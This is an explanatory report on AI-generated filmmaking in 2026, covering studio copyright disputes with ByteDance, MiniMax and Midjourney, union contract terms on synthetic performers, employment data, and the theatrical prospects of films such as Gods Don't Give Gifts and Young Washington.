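Ruairi Robinson posted the Seedance clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on February 11, 2026, the day of Avary's interview. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces his post. Copyright does not cover an actor's face, so the actors' union complained about the use of its members' likenesses. The studios complained mainly about other Seedance videos, which showed their characters.

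Disney accused ByteDance of keeping a pirate library of characters from Marvel, *Star Wars* and other franchises, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement* (2026). Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent one on February 20. It was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

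ByteDance promised better safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". In a letter quoted by ArcaMax, the MPA rejected that description, saying ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' films without consent. A filter can stop a user from generating Spider-Man, but it doesn't address the footage ByteDance had already copied to train the model.

The MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on August 17. It covers ByteDance's video and image models, including Seedance, but the two sides did not readily share its details, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*. Seedance 2.5, released in July, already had stronger protections. The statements TheWrap printed mention "guardrails" and further cooperation, but no payment or licence for training. A filmmaker who uses Seedance 2.5 is probably less likely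 to generate a famous character by accident, but cannot assume that the studios have approved the model.

The memorandum also does not help people outside the MPA. In October a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by YouTube creators who accuse ByteDance of taking millions of their videos to train its video models. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

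### The studios' lawsuits

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have sued two other companies, Midjourney and MiniMax. In three complaints, all filed in 2025, the studios object to the training but focus more on the pictures and videos that users generate, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out. This makes the cases especially relevant to filmmakers, who publish what the models generate.

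On May 22, 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a copyright suit by Disney and other studios against MiniMax, the Chinese company that runs the video generator Hailuo. MiniMax had advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", using pictures of the studios' superheroes. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) sets out the judge's reasoning. MiniMax had applied for an American trademark, which was enough at that stage to bring it before an American court. Copyright can cover a distinctive character as well as the film the character appears in. The studios' sample pictures made it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing images on request. The judge only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, would amount to infringement, and the studios have yet to prove them.

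The studios also alleged that Hailuo often added costumes, accessories and background details that were not in the prompt. American copyright law does not require intent for infringement, so a filmmaker who asks for a masked hero and gets a costume close to a famous one can be liable without having recognised the resemblance.

The Midjourney case is further along. According to the law firm McKool Smith, Midjourney relies on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and argues that it does not control what its users create. Courts decide whether a use is fair by considering its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

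In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to reject the claim that it is responsible for its users' infringement. It cited a Supreme Court decision from March that limited such claims against internet providers. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled by mid-October.

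On September 29, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the company must give the studios' lawyers, in storage they control, a copy of all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios should then be able to check which of their films Midjourney used. Outsiders have mostly had to guess this from the models' output.

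All the defendants in these cases are companies that make models. A film would normally infringe only if it contained something recognisably copied, so a win for the studios would not by itself make every film produced with Midjourney or Hailuo an infringement. The more immediate risk for a producer is that a court restricts a model, or its owner withdraws it, before the film is finished.

### The Schiff and Curtis bill

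A Senate bill might make it easier to check an AI model's training data without a lawsuit. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act, or CLEAR Act, on February 10, 2026. It would require AI companies to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they used to train a model before they release it. Companies would also have to file notices for models already on the market, and the Office would publish all the notices in a database, according to PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026).

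The actors' union, both branches of the Writers Guild and several music organisations endorsed the CLEAR Act (S.3813), according to Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026). PolicyRisk's *CLEAR Act* lists the bill as "Introduced", the first step in Congress.

The bill would require disclosure but would not decide whether the training was lawful. It could even make a producer's film harder to sell at first, because a distributor could look up the model used to make it and find its own films on the disclosed list.

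### What a producer can offer a buyer

A producer can choose a model whose maker licensed the training footage. Moonvalley, for example, released a video model called Marey in 2025 and says it trained Marey only on licensed material. Licensing removes most of the objection to training and makes the model less likely to reproduce a character like Spider-Man by accident. But it doesn't make the output any easier to own, because a shot from a licensed model has no more human authorship than a shot from Seedance.

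Records help a film company establish ownership, and the law firm Knobbe Martens advises people who use AI to document their creative contribution thoroughly. The company could keep the script drafts, drawings, shot lists and editing files, most of which it would have anyway. But records can also help the other side in a lawsuit, as a log showing that somebody asked for a snow queen "like Elsa" would help Disney.

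Some AI companies, including Adobe, have offered certain business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses if somebody sues over the output. An indemnity is worth only as much as the company can pay, and it usually comes with conditions, so a distributor's lawyer would want to read the contract.

A user can also promise to indemnify the AI company. Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker* reports that MiniMax has argued Disney must indemnify it because Disney accepted Hailuo's terms of use when it tested the service before suing. Disney denies that any such contract exists. The argument looks strained against Disney, but a filmmaker who signed up to make a film would find it harder to deny having accepted the terms.

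A buyer of Avary's Christmas film would want to know which models generated its images. Neither No Film School nor Ruimy names a model used for his films, and the models cannot be inferred from Massive's partnership with Genvid, because Genvid's software works with several companies' models. Avary and Massive would not have to name the models publicly, but they would probably have to disclose them to a distributor or an insurer, along with the rest of the chain of title, before anyone agreed to release the film.

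## What AI-made films mean for actors, writers and crews

Much of the hostility to AI that Avary complained about to Rogan concerns jobs. Avary answered it only indirectly, by calling this an exciting time for independent cinema. Spelled out, the argument behind that remark runs roughly as follows:

1. Many independent films never get made because nobody will pay for them.
2. AI makes some of them cheap enough to finance.
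3. Nobody would otherwise have worked on these films, so every job on them is a new one.
4. AI therefore adds work, and new people get to make films.

Kévin Mendiboure's *Catacombs*, which found no producer for ten years, fits this account. So does *The Inverse Zone*, a Chinese mystery series about monsters. Three people in their twenties or younger made it, and each of its first three episodes drew more than a million likes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. One of them, Hu Hai, said that live-action filming had cost too much for small teams (Li and Li, 2026, *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*).

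Albert Cheng, who leads the team developing AI tools at Amazon MGM Studios, made a similar case in February 2026. In remarks quoted by Parkel, he said filming costs so much that it is hard to make more and hard "to take great risk". He also said AI could speed up people's innovation but would not replace it. That doesn't rule out job losses, because a studio could keep all of that innovation and still employ half as many people.

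The critics start from the same low price and reach the opposite conclusion:

1. A generated film is cheap mainly because the producer does not hire actors and a crew.
2. It competes with conventional films for viewers and investors.
3. Some conventional films will lose that competition, and the people who would have made them will lose paid work.

In 2025 this became a public quarrel over Tilly Norwood, an "actress" that the production company Particle6 created with AI. When talent agencies showed interest in representing the character, the actor Melissa Barrera wrote that she hoped clients would leave any agent who did so. Mara Wilson, the star of *Matilda*, asked about the "hundreds of living young women" whose faces, she said, were used to create the character: "You couldn't hire any of them?" Her description is probably too literal, since image models do not paste particular faces together,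 but her question about hiring does not depend on it.

The two sides mostly disagree on the factual question of whether AI films replace conventional films or add to them. The effect on jobs also depends heavily on how many people each film employs. Suppose a conventional independent film employs 150 people and a fully generated one employs 15, as *Hell Grind* did. Ten generated films then provide as many jobs as one conventional film. If AI adds fifty films a year and six conventional films lose their financing as a result, fewer people have work, even though audiences have 44 more films. If the fifty AI films were hybrids that employed 75 people each, they could replace 25 conventional films before total employment fell.

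### Who works on a generated film

The methods behind *Catacombs* and *Hell Grind* suggest what happens to the jobs on an ordinary production.

| Job on a conventional film | On a fully generated film |
|---|---|
| Screen actors, extras and stunt performers | Disappear, though voice actors may remain |
| Camera, lighting and sound crew on set | Mostly disappear; somebody still plans the shots and light |
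| Set builders, costume makers, make-up artists, drivers and caterers | Disappear |
| Production designers and storyboard artists | Shrink |
| Visual effects artists and assistant editors | Shrink; some repair generated shots |
| Writer, director, editor and composer | Remain, but one person may do several of these jobs |
| People who write prompts, sort clips and maintain the software | Appear |

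Some film workers can move into AI production. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes former animators, cinematographers and effects artists who now help build systems that write, storyboard and generate short dramas. But a studio that needs only one person per drama cannot hire many of the people it displaces.

Repairing AI output can also take substantial work. The owner of an effects company described a television production where 15 artists fixed the AI's output, and said their wages cancelled out the savings. The example comes from Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California's creative industries based on employment data and more than 20 interviews. *Creative Disruption* found that AI generally replaces tasks, such as removing a wire from a shot, rather than workers. But one video editor interviewed for the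 study reported no longer having a budget for an assistant, only suggestions about "great tools". Assistants learn the trade by working beside experienced editors, so cutting those jobs may also leave fewer trained editors later.

David Bianchi's short clip shows how much AI can save. Seitz reports that generating it cost about $2,500, and that Bianchi estimated filming it would have cost $1.5 million to $2 million. Even if his team's 200 hours of work are priced at $50 an hour, the total is $12,500, less than 1% of the lower estimate. A critic could fairly object that much of the money saved would have paid performers and crew. Bianchi could reply that nobody was likely to give him $1.5 million for a clip that short, in which case no crew lost work because of it.

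### *Three Guns at Dawn*

Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, plans to make a whole feature with generated characters. According to The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*, he wrote *Three Guns at Dawn* in 2023 and sold it to Netflix, with the director Antoine Fuqua attached as producer. The film is about three criminal brothers in Los Angeles who try to kill one another.

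Schrader said in September 2026 that Black actors had turned down the parts because the story had no good Black characters, and that the project "sort of died" until AI meant he "didn't need Black actors". After an angry response, he changed his explanation. He wrote that he and Fuqua could have found Black actors, but not three whose names would bring in financing, and that he had the same trouble after rewriting the brothers as white. "AI actors need not be bankable," he added. *‘Taxi Driver’ Writer Paul Schrader* (Giacomazzo, 2026) also quotes the filmmaker Boots Riley, who said it was a lie that Black actors would not play criminals.

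Schrader's second explanation supports the first half of Avary's argument, since a film that investors would not back may now get made. It supports the claim about jobs less well. Unknown actors are not bankable either, and if AI makes the film cheap enough to do without stars, Schrader could put three unknown actors in front of generated streets. He has chosen not to, and says he is making the film mostly because the technology fascinates him. *Three Guns at Dawn* would therefore add a film but no on-screen acting jobs. "Those jobs are gone, babe," Schrader said of Hollywood's resistance to AI. He also said he had three films without AI lined up.

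Film Stories' *“AI came along, and I didn’t need Black actors” says Paul Schrader* raises an objection that job counts would not capture. Actors who dislike how a script portrays people like them can refuse the part, and if enough of them refuse, the film may not get made. A director who generates the cast no longer needs actors to agree. If Schrader's later account is right, the obstacle was money rather than actors' refusal, but the objection would still apply to other films.

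### American film employment

Employment in American film and video production fell 36%, from 289,100 people in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). The 2022 figure was unusually high because streaming services were commissioning more than their subscription income covered. Compared with February 2020, employment was down 24%.

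The timing suggests that AI did not cause most of the decline in employment. Nearly nine-tenths of the decline had happened by January 2025, when employment was down to 196,600, and Seedance 2.0 appeared more than a year later. The actors' and writers' strikes of 2023 caused much of the early drop.

Many jobs also moved. When a studio shoots in Hungary to save money, for example, the work goes to a Hungarian crew instead of an American one. Hall (2026) reports in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* that theatrical film production in Los Angeles County fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and that a county report attributed more than three-quarters of the drop to lost market share. Among people who work on the major American studios' films, the share working on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%, according to a study commissioned by several Hollywood unions and described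 in Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*.

Otis College tested whether AI explained the 29.6% fall in California's film, television and sound employment from late 2022 through 2025. If AI were responsible, the occupations most exposed to it should have lost the most jobs. Instead, the most exposed creative occupations grew faster than the rest of the state's economy, while actors and dancers, whose work seemed much less exposed, lost jobs.

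This test's weak point is how it measures exposure. One of the study's three measures counts tasks a language model could automate, and another dates from 2021. Neither was designed to show whether a video model can replace an actor. The study is good evidence that AI had not caused the slump by 2025, but it provides little evidence about 2026.

In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) is more suspicious of AI. He points out that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. But competition from social media video, which he names among the other possible causes, would produce the same pattern. He also notes that media companies keep quiet about their use of AI to avoid a backlash and protect their copyrights. Some workers interviewed for the Otis study hid their own use too, one for fear of looking expendable. Surveys and interviews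 may therefore understate how much work AI already does.

The trade site People Matters blames AI for job losses, citing industry professionals who say it is replacing whole layers of work in animation, including storyboarding and rigging (building the digital skeleton that lets a character move). It also reports that the film and sound business in Los Angeles County lost 6,700 jobs in the year to May 2026, but that total does not show why. Location shooting in the city fell 12% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and TheWrap's *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (2026) attributes the drop to reality shows leaving. AI probably explains little of the American decline so far, although it may now be eliminating jobs in animation and post-production.

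### Chinese micro-dramas

The evidence of replacement is much clearer in China. Micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes watched on phones, employed large numbers of young actors until recently. AI versions barely existed in 2025. In the first half of 2026, about 1,600 new ones came out every day, according to government figures cited in *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026).

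*Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) reports that AI productions made up more than 95% of new micro-dramas in the first quarter. That share alone is little evidence that companies have cut back on filming. With 1,600 AI dramas a day, it would exceed 95% even if companies were still filming as many dramas as they wanted, at 80 a day.

The fall in actors' pay is better evidence. Chen cites a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that by July leading actors' pay had fallen by more than half, and mid-level actors' pay by more than 80% on average. Extras' daily wages had dropped below 100 yuan, or about $14. Oksana, a 26-year-old actress who used to have back-to-back bookings, said many of the companies she worked for had switched to AI and stopped filming. Chen also mentions shrinking investment in live-action dramas, which may be partly a separate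 cause of the fall in pay and partly a result of the switch to AI.

In November, China's broadcasting regulator repeated its support for live-action micro-dramas and told platforms to have people review all content before release, according to Jiang's *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas* (2026).

Feature films may not follow the same course. Companies make micro-dramas quickly, and few depend on a famous cast, whereas many features do. By that reasoning, little-known actors in inexpensive genre films and the crews of those films are at greater risk than stars.

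### The 2026 union agreements

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA) both signed new four-year contracts in 2026 with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. SAG-AFTRA's members approved their contract with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported, and it runs until June 2030.

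The actors' contract has separate rules for "Synthetics" and digital replicas. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) defines a Synthetic as a generated figure that convincingly passes for a human performer, in a role for which the producer has hired no human performer. It must also not be recognisable as a particular performer, and no human may supply its voice. On this wording, the generated characters in films like *On This Day… 1776* would not be Synthetics, because human actors voice them.

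Producers who have accepted the contract state that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Before using one, they have to notify the union and bargain. If they break these terms, the union can take them to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned in the role.

The contract does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, but it requires a producer to show that the Synthetic offers more than either a human or a digital replica would. A replica is a digital copy of a real performer, who must consent and be paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expected this requirement to rule out many uses, because a replica can do nearly everything a Synthetic can. Schrader's reason for generating his three brothers, a lack of bankable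 actors, would be hard to defend under this test because it concerns financing rather than what the generated characters add to the film.

The studios rejected a simpler idea, known in the industry as the "Tilly Tax". It would have made a producer pay the union what a human actor would have earned, so using a Synthetic would have saved nothing on wages. Under the terms the studios accepted, Crabtree-Ireland expected bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and he thought the delay and uncertain outcome would deter producers. That may work for a studio with a shooting schedule and a rented stage, but a small team generating shots at its desks could work on other scenes while it waited.

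The new rules for replicas are more precise. If a producer uses a replica that somebody else made, the actor must receive at least the daily minimum wage, plus residuals (payments for later showings) if a live performance would earn them. Studios cannot use replicas to get around a strike. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, they will need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub the performance into another language.

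The writers' contract changed less. It runs until May 2030, and WGA (2026) reports that 90.38% of voting members approved it. It keeps the protections won in the 2023 strike, under which a company cannot require writers to use AI, cannot credit AI as a writer, and must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. According to the WGA's summary, a company must now also notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the summary mentions no guaranteed payment for writers.

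These contracts bind the AMPTP's members and other companies that sign them. None of the coverage of Avary's announcement reports whether General Cinema Dynamics or Massive Studios has signed either one. Independent producers often sign for a single film, usually because both unions tell their members not to work for companies that have not signed. Avary will probably have to accept SAG-AFTRA's terms if he wants well-known actors in the Christmas film, but not if he generates the whole cast. The contract therefore has the least effect on films that employ the fewest actors. Neither agreement covers most crew members, who belong to a different union, IATSE.

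### The Academy's rules

In May 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, changed its rules for films released that year. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) allow only roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" to compete for acting awards, and require screenplays to be "human-authored". The Academy can also ask filmmakers how they used generative AI. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) called the change a blow for Tilly Norwood, whose Instagram account had carried the line "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" in March.

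The Academy's rules do not ban AI. They leave voters to decide whether people really directed the creative work (Binns and Thomas, 2026, *Most mainstream films already use AI*). A script that Avary wrote himself could compete for a writing award even if a model generated every image in the film, but the generated performances could not compete for acting awards. Producers of prestige dramas have reason to care, because acting nominations help sell their films. Family Christmas films rarely get acting nominations, so the rule gives Avary little reason to hire actors for his.

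## Whether the films reach theatres and find an audience

Avary promised Rogan that his family Christmas film would be in theatres "this holiday season". By December 6, 2026, no title, trailer, distributor or release date for it had turned up. Several other films made with AI got further that year, but only one drew a large paying audience, and its makers used AI for only part of it.

### The stages of making a film

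A film normally passes through six stages. In development, a writer works on the script and a producer looks for money. In pre-production, the producer hires the cast and crew, who plan the shoot. Production is the shoot. In post-production, editors assemble the footage and others add effects, sound and music. The producer then needs a distribution deal, unless a distributor bought the film earlier through a pre-sale. The last stage is release, when the public can buy tickets.

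| Stage | Conventional film | Fully generated film | What outsiders may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Script and financing | The same | An announcement, or nothing |
| Pre-production | Casting, sets, schedule | Character sheets, pictures of locations, shot list | Casting news, if there is a cast |
| Production | The shoot | Generating clips | Reports from the set, if there is one |
| Post-production | Editing, effects, sound, music | Much the same, but editing overlaps with generating | A trailer |
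| Distribution deal | A distributor agrees to release the film | The same | An announcement |
| Release | Theatres sell tickets | The same | Showtimes |

Once a conventional film starts shooting, it will probably be finished. By then the producer has hired a crew and committed much of the budget, so stopping is expensive. A team can start generating a film with AI for about a dollar, the price of one six-second clip, and can stop at almost no cost. Avary's statement in February that three features were "in active production" therefore did not guarantee that his team would finish any of them.

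The way a film reaches theatres and finds an audience hardly changes with how the filmmaker produced the images. Theatre owners still need a finished film and some reason to think people will come.

### Avary's films in December 2026

News and web searches on December 6 for Avary's name together with General Cinema Dynamics and "Christmas" found only coverage of the February announcement. The film could be running late or waiting for a distributor rather than cancelled. The searches could also have missed an announcement by Massive Studios that didn't mention Avary.

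A wide release in December now looks very unlikely, however, because parents have to hear about a family film before they can take their children to it. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a fully generated science fiction film, gives a rough idea of how much notice even an unconventional release involves. Its makers publicised their plans on November 5, four weeks before it opened in one theatre and eleven weeks before its wide release. Its trailer was already playing in theatres when they did so, according to *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters* (Takahashi, 2026).

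December is also a bad month to look for screens at the last minute. The A.V. Club's *Dunesday leads December's busy holiday film season* (2026) previews a month that includes both *Dune: Part Three* and *Avengers: Doomsday*. Avary could still technically keep his promise by hiring a theatre or two for a week.

His faith-based film has more time. Easter falls on March 28, 2027, so he could announce the film in early January and still give as much notice as *Gods Don't Give Gifts* had before its wide release. The searches found no news of the faith-based film either, but they focused on the Christmas film and are weaker evidence about the other two. Avary never gave a release date for the romantic war epic.

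### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

Zack London, the director, built a following by posting AI-generated clips under the name Gossip Goblin. His first feature tells four connected stories about a future in which people alter their bodies and minds with technology. One includes a fight to the death between a man and a mollusk. London told CBS News that the film is "fairly critical of technology and AI", and he is aware of the irony.

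Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that the film opened in Los Angeles on December 4. This was a qualifying run, a short booking that makes a film eligible for awards, and it was due to end on December 10. The wide release is set for January 22, 2027, and some large theatre chains have said they will show the film. In November the Academy ruled it ineligible for the animated feature Oscar because the award's rules define animation as a human craft.

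No box office figure had appeared by December 6, and even a high one would prove little about demand for the film. If the theatre has 200 seats and shows the film four times a day at $12 a ticket, a sold-out week would bring in $67,200.

There were no critics' reviews yet either. Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, quotes three mixed reactions from Rotten Tomatoes users and warns that the users may not have attended. One called the film "bold, unsettling, and deeply resonant", and another complained of bad visuals and poor writing. The third is the most interesting for Avary because it came from someone who loves AI content and thought the film mostly looked beautiful, but found the story lacking and felt sleepy.

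About 31 people worked on the film, and London said the team put in 60-hour weeks for a year. The 31 include voice actors, composers and people who record sound effects, most of whom probably didn't work the whole year. But even five people working those hours for fifty weeks would have put in 15,000 hours, three times the estimate, based on David Bianchi's short clip, for a ninety-minute film. To match that in the ten months he had, Avary would need about nine people working forty hours a week.

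Edward Saatchi, chief executive of Fable Studios, the AI company that produced the film, said the team was presenting it to theatres as animation because that made the theatres more comfortable. He also tells sceptical theatre owners that people wrote and made the film. London's description is closer to Avary's. He calls AI "a new form of CGI" that makes otherwise unaffordable images possible. The comparison fits this film better than it fits some fully generated films, because human actors perform all the voices.

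The release plan follows that of *Iron Lung*, a horror film that the YouTuber Mark Fischbach, known as Markiplier, distributed himself with great success. Saatchi told Takahashi that the trailer for *Gods Don't Give Gifts* had 16 million views. If one view in a hundred led to the sale of a $12 ticket, the film would gross about $1.9 million, though many of the views were probably repeats or came from people who were only curious.

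Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, called the film a possible test of how receptive audiences are to AI-generated movies. The test is favourable because London's followers already like watching AI-generated video. A family choosing a Christmas film has no such attachment, so success in January would be only modest evidence that Avary's film could sell.

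### The claim to be first

Reports disagree about what *Gods Don't Give Gifts* was the first to do. Camp calls it the first movie with AI-generated visuals, which is wrong. Hooroo Jackson's animated feature *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict* had a premiere, a streaming licence and a Blu-ray release, according to Hooroo Jackson's *DreadClub*, a page on his website. Jackson also made *Strings*, a drama set in the American South before the Civil War. According to the press release *The first completely AI photoreal live-action passing feature film*, he made it alone for less than $1,000, and viewers get a happy or a tragic ending at random.

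Another earlier film is *Dreams of Violets*, about the killing of Iranian protesters in January 2026. Its directors, Ash and Pooya Koosha, had never made a film before. The production company Fountain 0's announcement, *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), reports that they spent two months and less than $2,000 on it. All these details come from people promoting the films, but the films are enough to rule out the broadest version of the claim.

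CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) claims more narrowly that this was the first "major theatrical release" of a fully AI feature. One theatre for one week is not a major release, so the description will fit only if the January opening goes ahead. Cheng's version, the first AI-generated film with a theatrical release in the United States, is easier to defend. The main rival for that distinction is *Hell Grind*. An online invitation, *Hell Grind Premiere presented by Higgsfield AI*, promised the film's "first North American theatrical release" at an industry event called AI on the Lot. But guests had to register and wait for the host's approval, whereas theatres normally sell tickets to the public.

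The description "fully AI" may also need a small qualification. CBS News reported that every image was created with AI, but Inquisitr mentions a brief physical appearance by the musician Grimes. If the film includes camera footage of her, it is strictly a hybrid with a very small amount of live action.

### *Hell Grind* after Cannes

*Hell Grind* matters more to Avary than most of these films because it cost almost exactly what he said a film should now cost. Higgsfield showed the trailer at a private event in Cannes in May and scheduled a May 21 screening for film buyers, according to JoBlo's *The explosive trailer for Hell Grind presents the first sci-fi heist film*. In June the company showed the film at a London hotel to invited guests, including Barlow (2026), who wrote *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in two weeks*. The screening at AI on the Lot was also for approved guests. No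 general release had turned up by early December.

In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind*, Bleasdale treats the Cannes premiere as a publicist's trick because it took place in the town, not at the festival. A premiere like this, or an announcement on a popular podcast, can get a producer a lot of coverage without a commitment from a distributor.

JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* says the characters looked nearly human except for their eyes. The reviewer was unsure whether he would have recognised the film as AI-generated if nobody had told him. He also complained that the motion juddered constantly, the effects looked like a long video game cutscene, and the fights had no weight or choreography. The characters' designs stayed fairly consistent, but one character suddenly gained a British accent and then lost it.

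Distributors may have turned *Hell Grind* down, or Higgsfield may not have tried very hard to sell it, since the film can pay for itself by attracting customers to the company's software. General Cinema Dynamics could benefit in a similar way if it has software to sell, but Avary's promise was specifically about theatres.

### The short film that AMC refused

In February, the same month as Avary's interview, the largest American theatre chain refused to show *Thanksgiving Day*, an animated short that the Kazakhstani filmmaker Igor Alferov made with Google's AI tools. The film had won the first Frame Forward AI Animated Film Festival, and its prize included a national run in the pre-show, the advertisements and clips that play before a feature.

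When word of this spread online, people got angry at AMC Theatres. The chain replied that it had nothing to do with the plan, which came from Screenvision Media, a company that runs the pre-show in fewer than 30% of AMC's American locations. AMC told Screenvision that AMC theatres would not take part. The headline of PetaPixel's *AI Film is Pulled From Theaters Following Backlash* (2026) overstates this, since the film had not started playing. Cartoon Brew described the run as pay-to-play and reported that it was unclear whether other chains would go ahead.

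The episode shows that complaints can make a theatre chain act very quickly. But AMC gave up almost nothing by refusing *Thanksgiving Day*, because it would have run in the pre-show, which nobody buys a ticket to see. With a feature, however, the theatre keeps a share of every ticket and sells popcorn to the audience. If the chains that have agreed to show *Gods Don't Give Gifts* do so in January, it will suggest that they object to AI films mainly when they can't make money from them.

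Another difference is that people who dislike AI can stay away from London's film, whereas an AMC customer who had paid for another film could not easily have avoided Alferov's.

### *Young Washington* and religious audiences

*Young Washington*, released on July 3, 2026, had the best commercial result of any film that openly used generative AI. It follows George Washington through the French and Indian War of the 1750s. Jon Erwin directed it for Wonder Project and Angel Studios, a distributor with a large following among the religious audience that Avary's Easter film is meant for. The film is more patriotic than devotional, so it is an imperfect guide to how an Easter film would do. It is also a war film set in the past, so it is relevant to Avary's romantic epic.

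Erwin used AI, for example, in a scene where Washington and a companion nearly drown in an icy river, which would have been dangerous to film even with stunt performers. According to Hiru News, the crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland and filmed close-ups of the actors in it with a raft and artificial ice. AI tools then helped generate the wider shots. The film is a hybrid in the ordinary sense, and a fair example of what Avary meant when he described AI as visual effects.

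Some viewers and critics hated the result. Net FM's *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* reports complaints that AI imagery in the battle scenes was obvious and broke the illusion. The reviewer Robert Kojder called it "unmistakable, hideous generative AI". Religious viewers also criticized the film, including the Catholic blogger behind the film blog 100catholicmovies, who considered the use of AI a waste of talent and creativity.

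The film still sold well, earning an estimated $20.8 million in 2,700 theatres over the holiday weekend and finishing third, according to FaithTalk 590's *'Young Washington' Shocks Hollywood with Top 3 Finish*. Its average of $7,721 per theatre nearly matched *Toy Story 5*'s. *Supergirl* was in its second weekend, when most films earn far less, so beating it means less than the report's emphasis suggests. Angel's own releases are a fairer comparison, and Movieguide's *YOUNG WASHINGTON Snags No. 2 July 4th Movie Spot, Director Begins Sequel* reports that this was the company's best three-day opening for a live-action film. Two days after the release, Erwin announced that he was writing another film, about 1776.

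Ticket sales for an Angel film can overstate how many people watched it. *Young Washington* ends with the actor Kelsey Grammer asking the audience to give the studio more money, which TheWrap's *'Young Washington' Review* condemns as gaming the system. When Angel released *Sound of Freedom* in 2023, supporters could pay for strangers' tickets. Some of the $20.8 million for *Young Washington* may have come in that way, but supporters who buy tickets for other people are not boycotting the film over AI.

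Avary would enter this market without Angel's following and, as far as is known, without a distributor. He would also have at least one competitor. Tampa Free Press' *The First Realistic AI Film Just Announced Major Distribution Deal* (2026) is a press release about a distribution deal for *Moses: Born of Water and Fire*, a 70-minute Bible epic that David J. Hoffman made with the help of AI. The deal suggests that a distributor thinks such a film can sell, though many distribution deals cover only streaming or home video.

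### What people say and what they pay for

Young people who use AI themselves often oppose it in films. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that younger audiences have embraced AI but that it still faces a lot of opposition in entertainment. That opposition is a bigger problem for a science fiction film such as London's, which depends on young adults, than for a Christmas film, where parents usually buy the tickets.

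General opposition to films made with AI is a poor guide to how many tickets a particular film will sell, partly because a film needs only a small share of the public to see it. At an assumed $12 a ticket, the opening weekend of *Young Washington* represents about 1.7 million tickets, or roughly one for every 200 Americans. If nine in ten Americans refused to see any film made with AI, 34 million people would remain, about twenty times that opening weekend's audience.

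Avary would need to sell even fewer tickets. If his Christmas film cost $450,000 to make and $2 million to advertise, and theatres kept half of ticket revenue, it would cover those costs after selling about 410,000 tickets, not counting any distributor's fee.

A poll also counts people who were never going to buy a ticket. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people say they would avoid an AI film, but only 50 of the 1,000 were interested in a Christmas film anyway. If 20 of those 50 object, the film loses 40% of its audience rather than 60%. The loss could also be larger than the poll suggests if the people most likely to see the film are the ones who object most.

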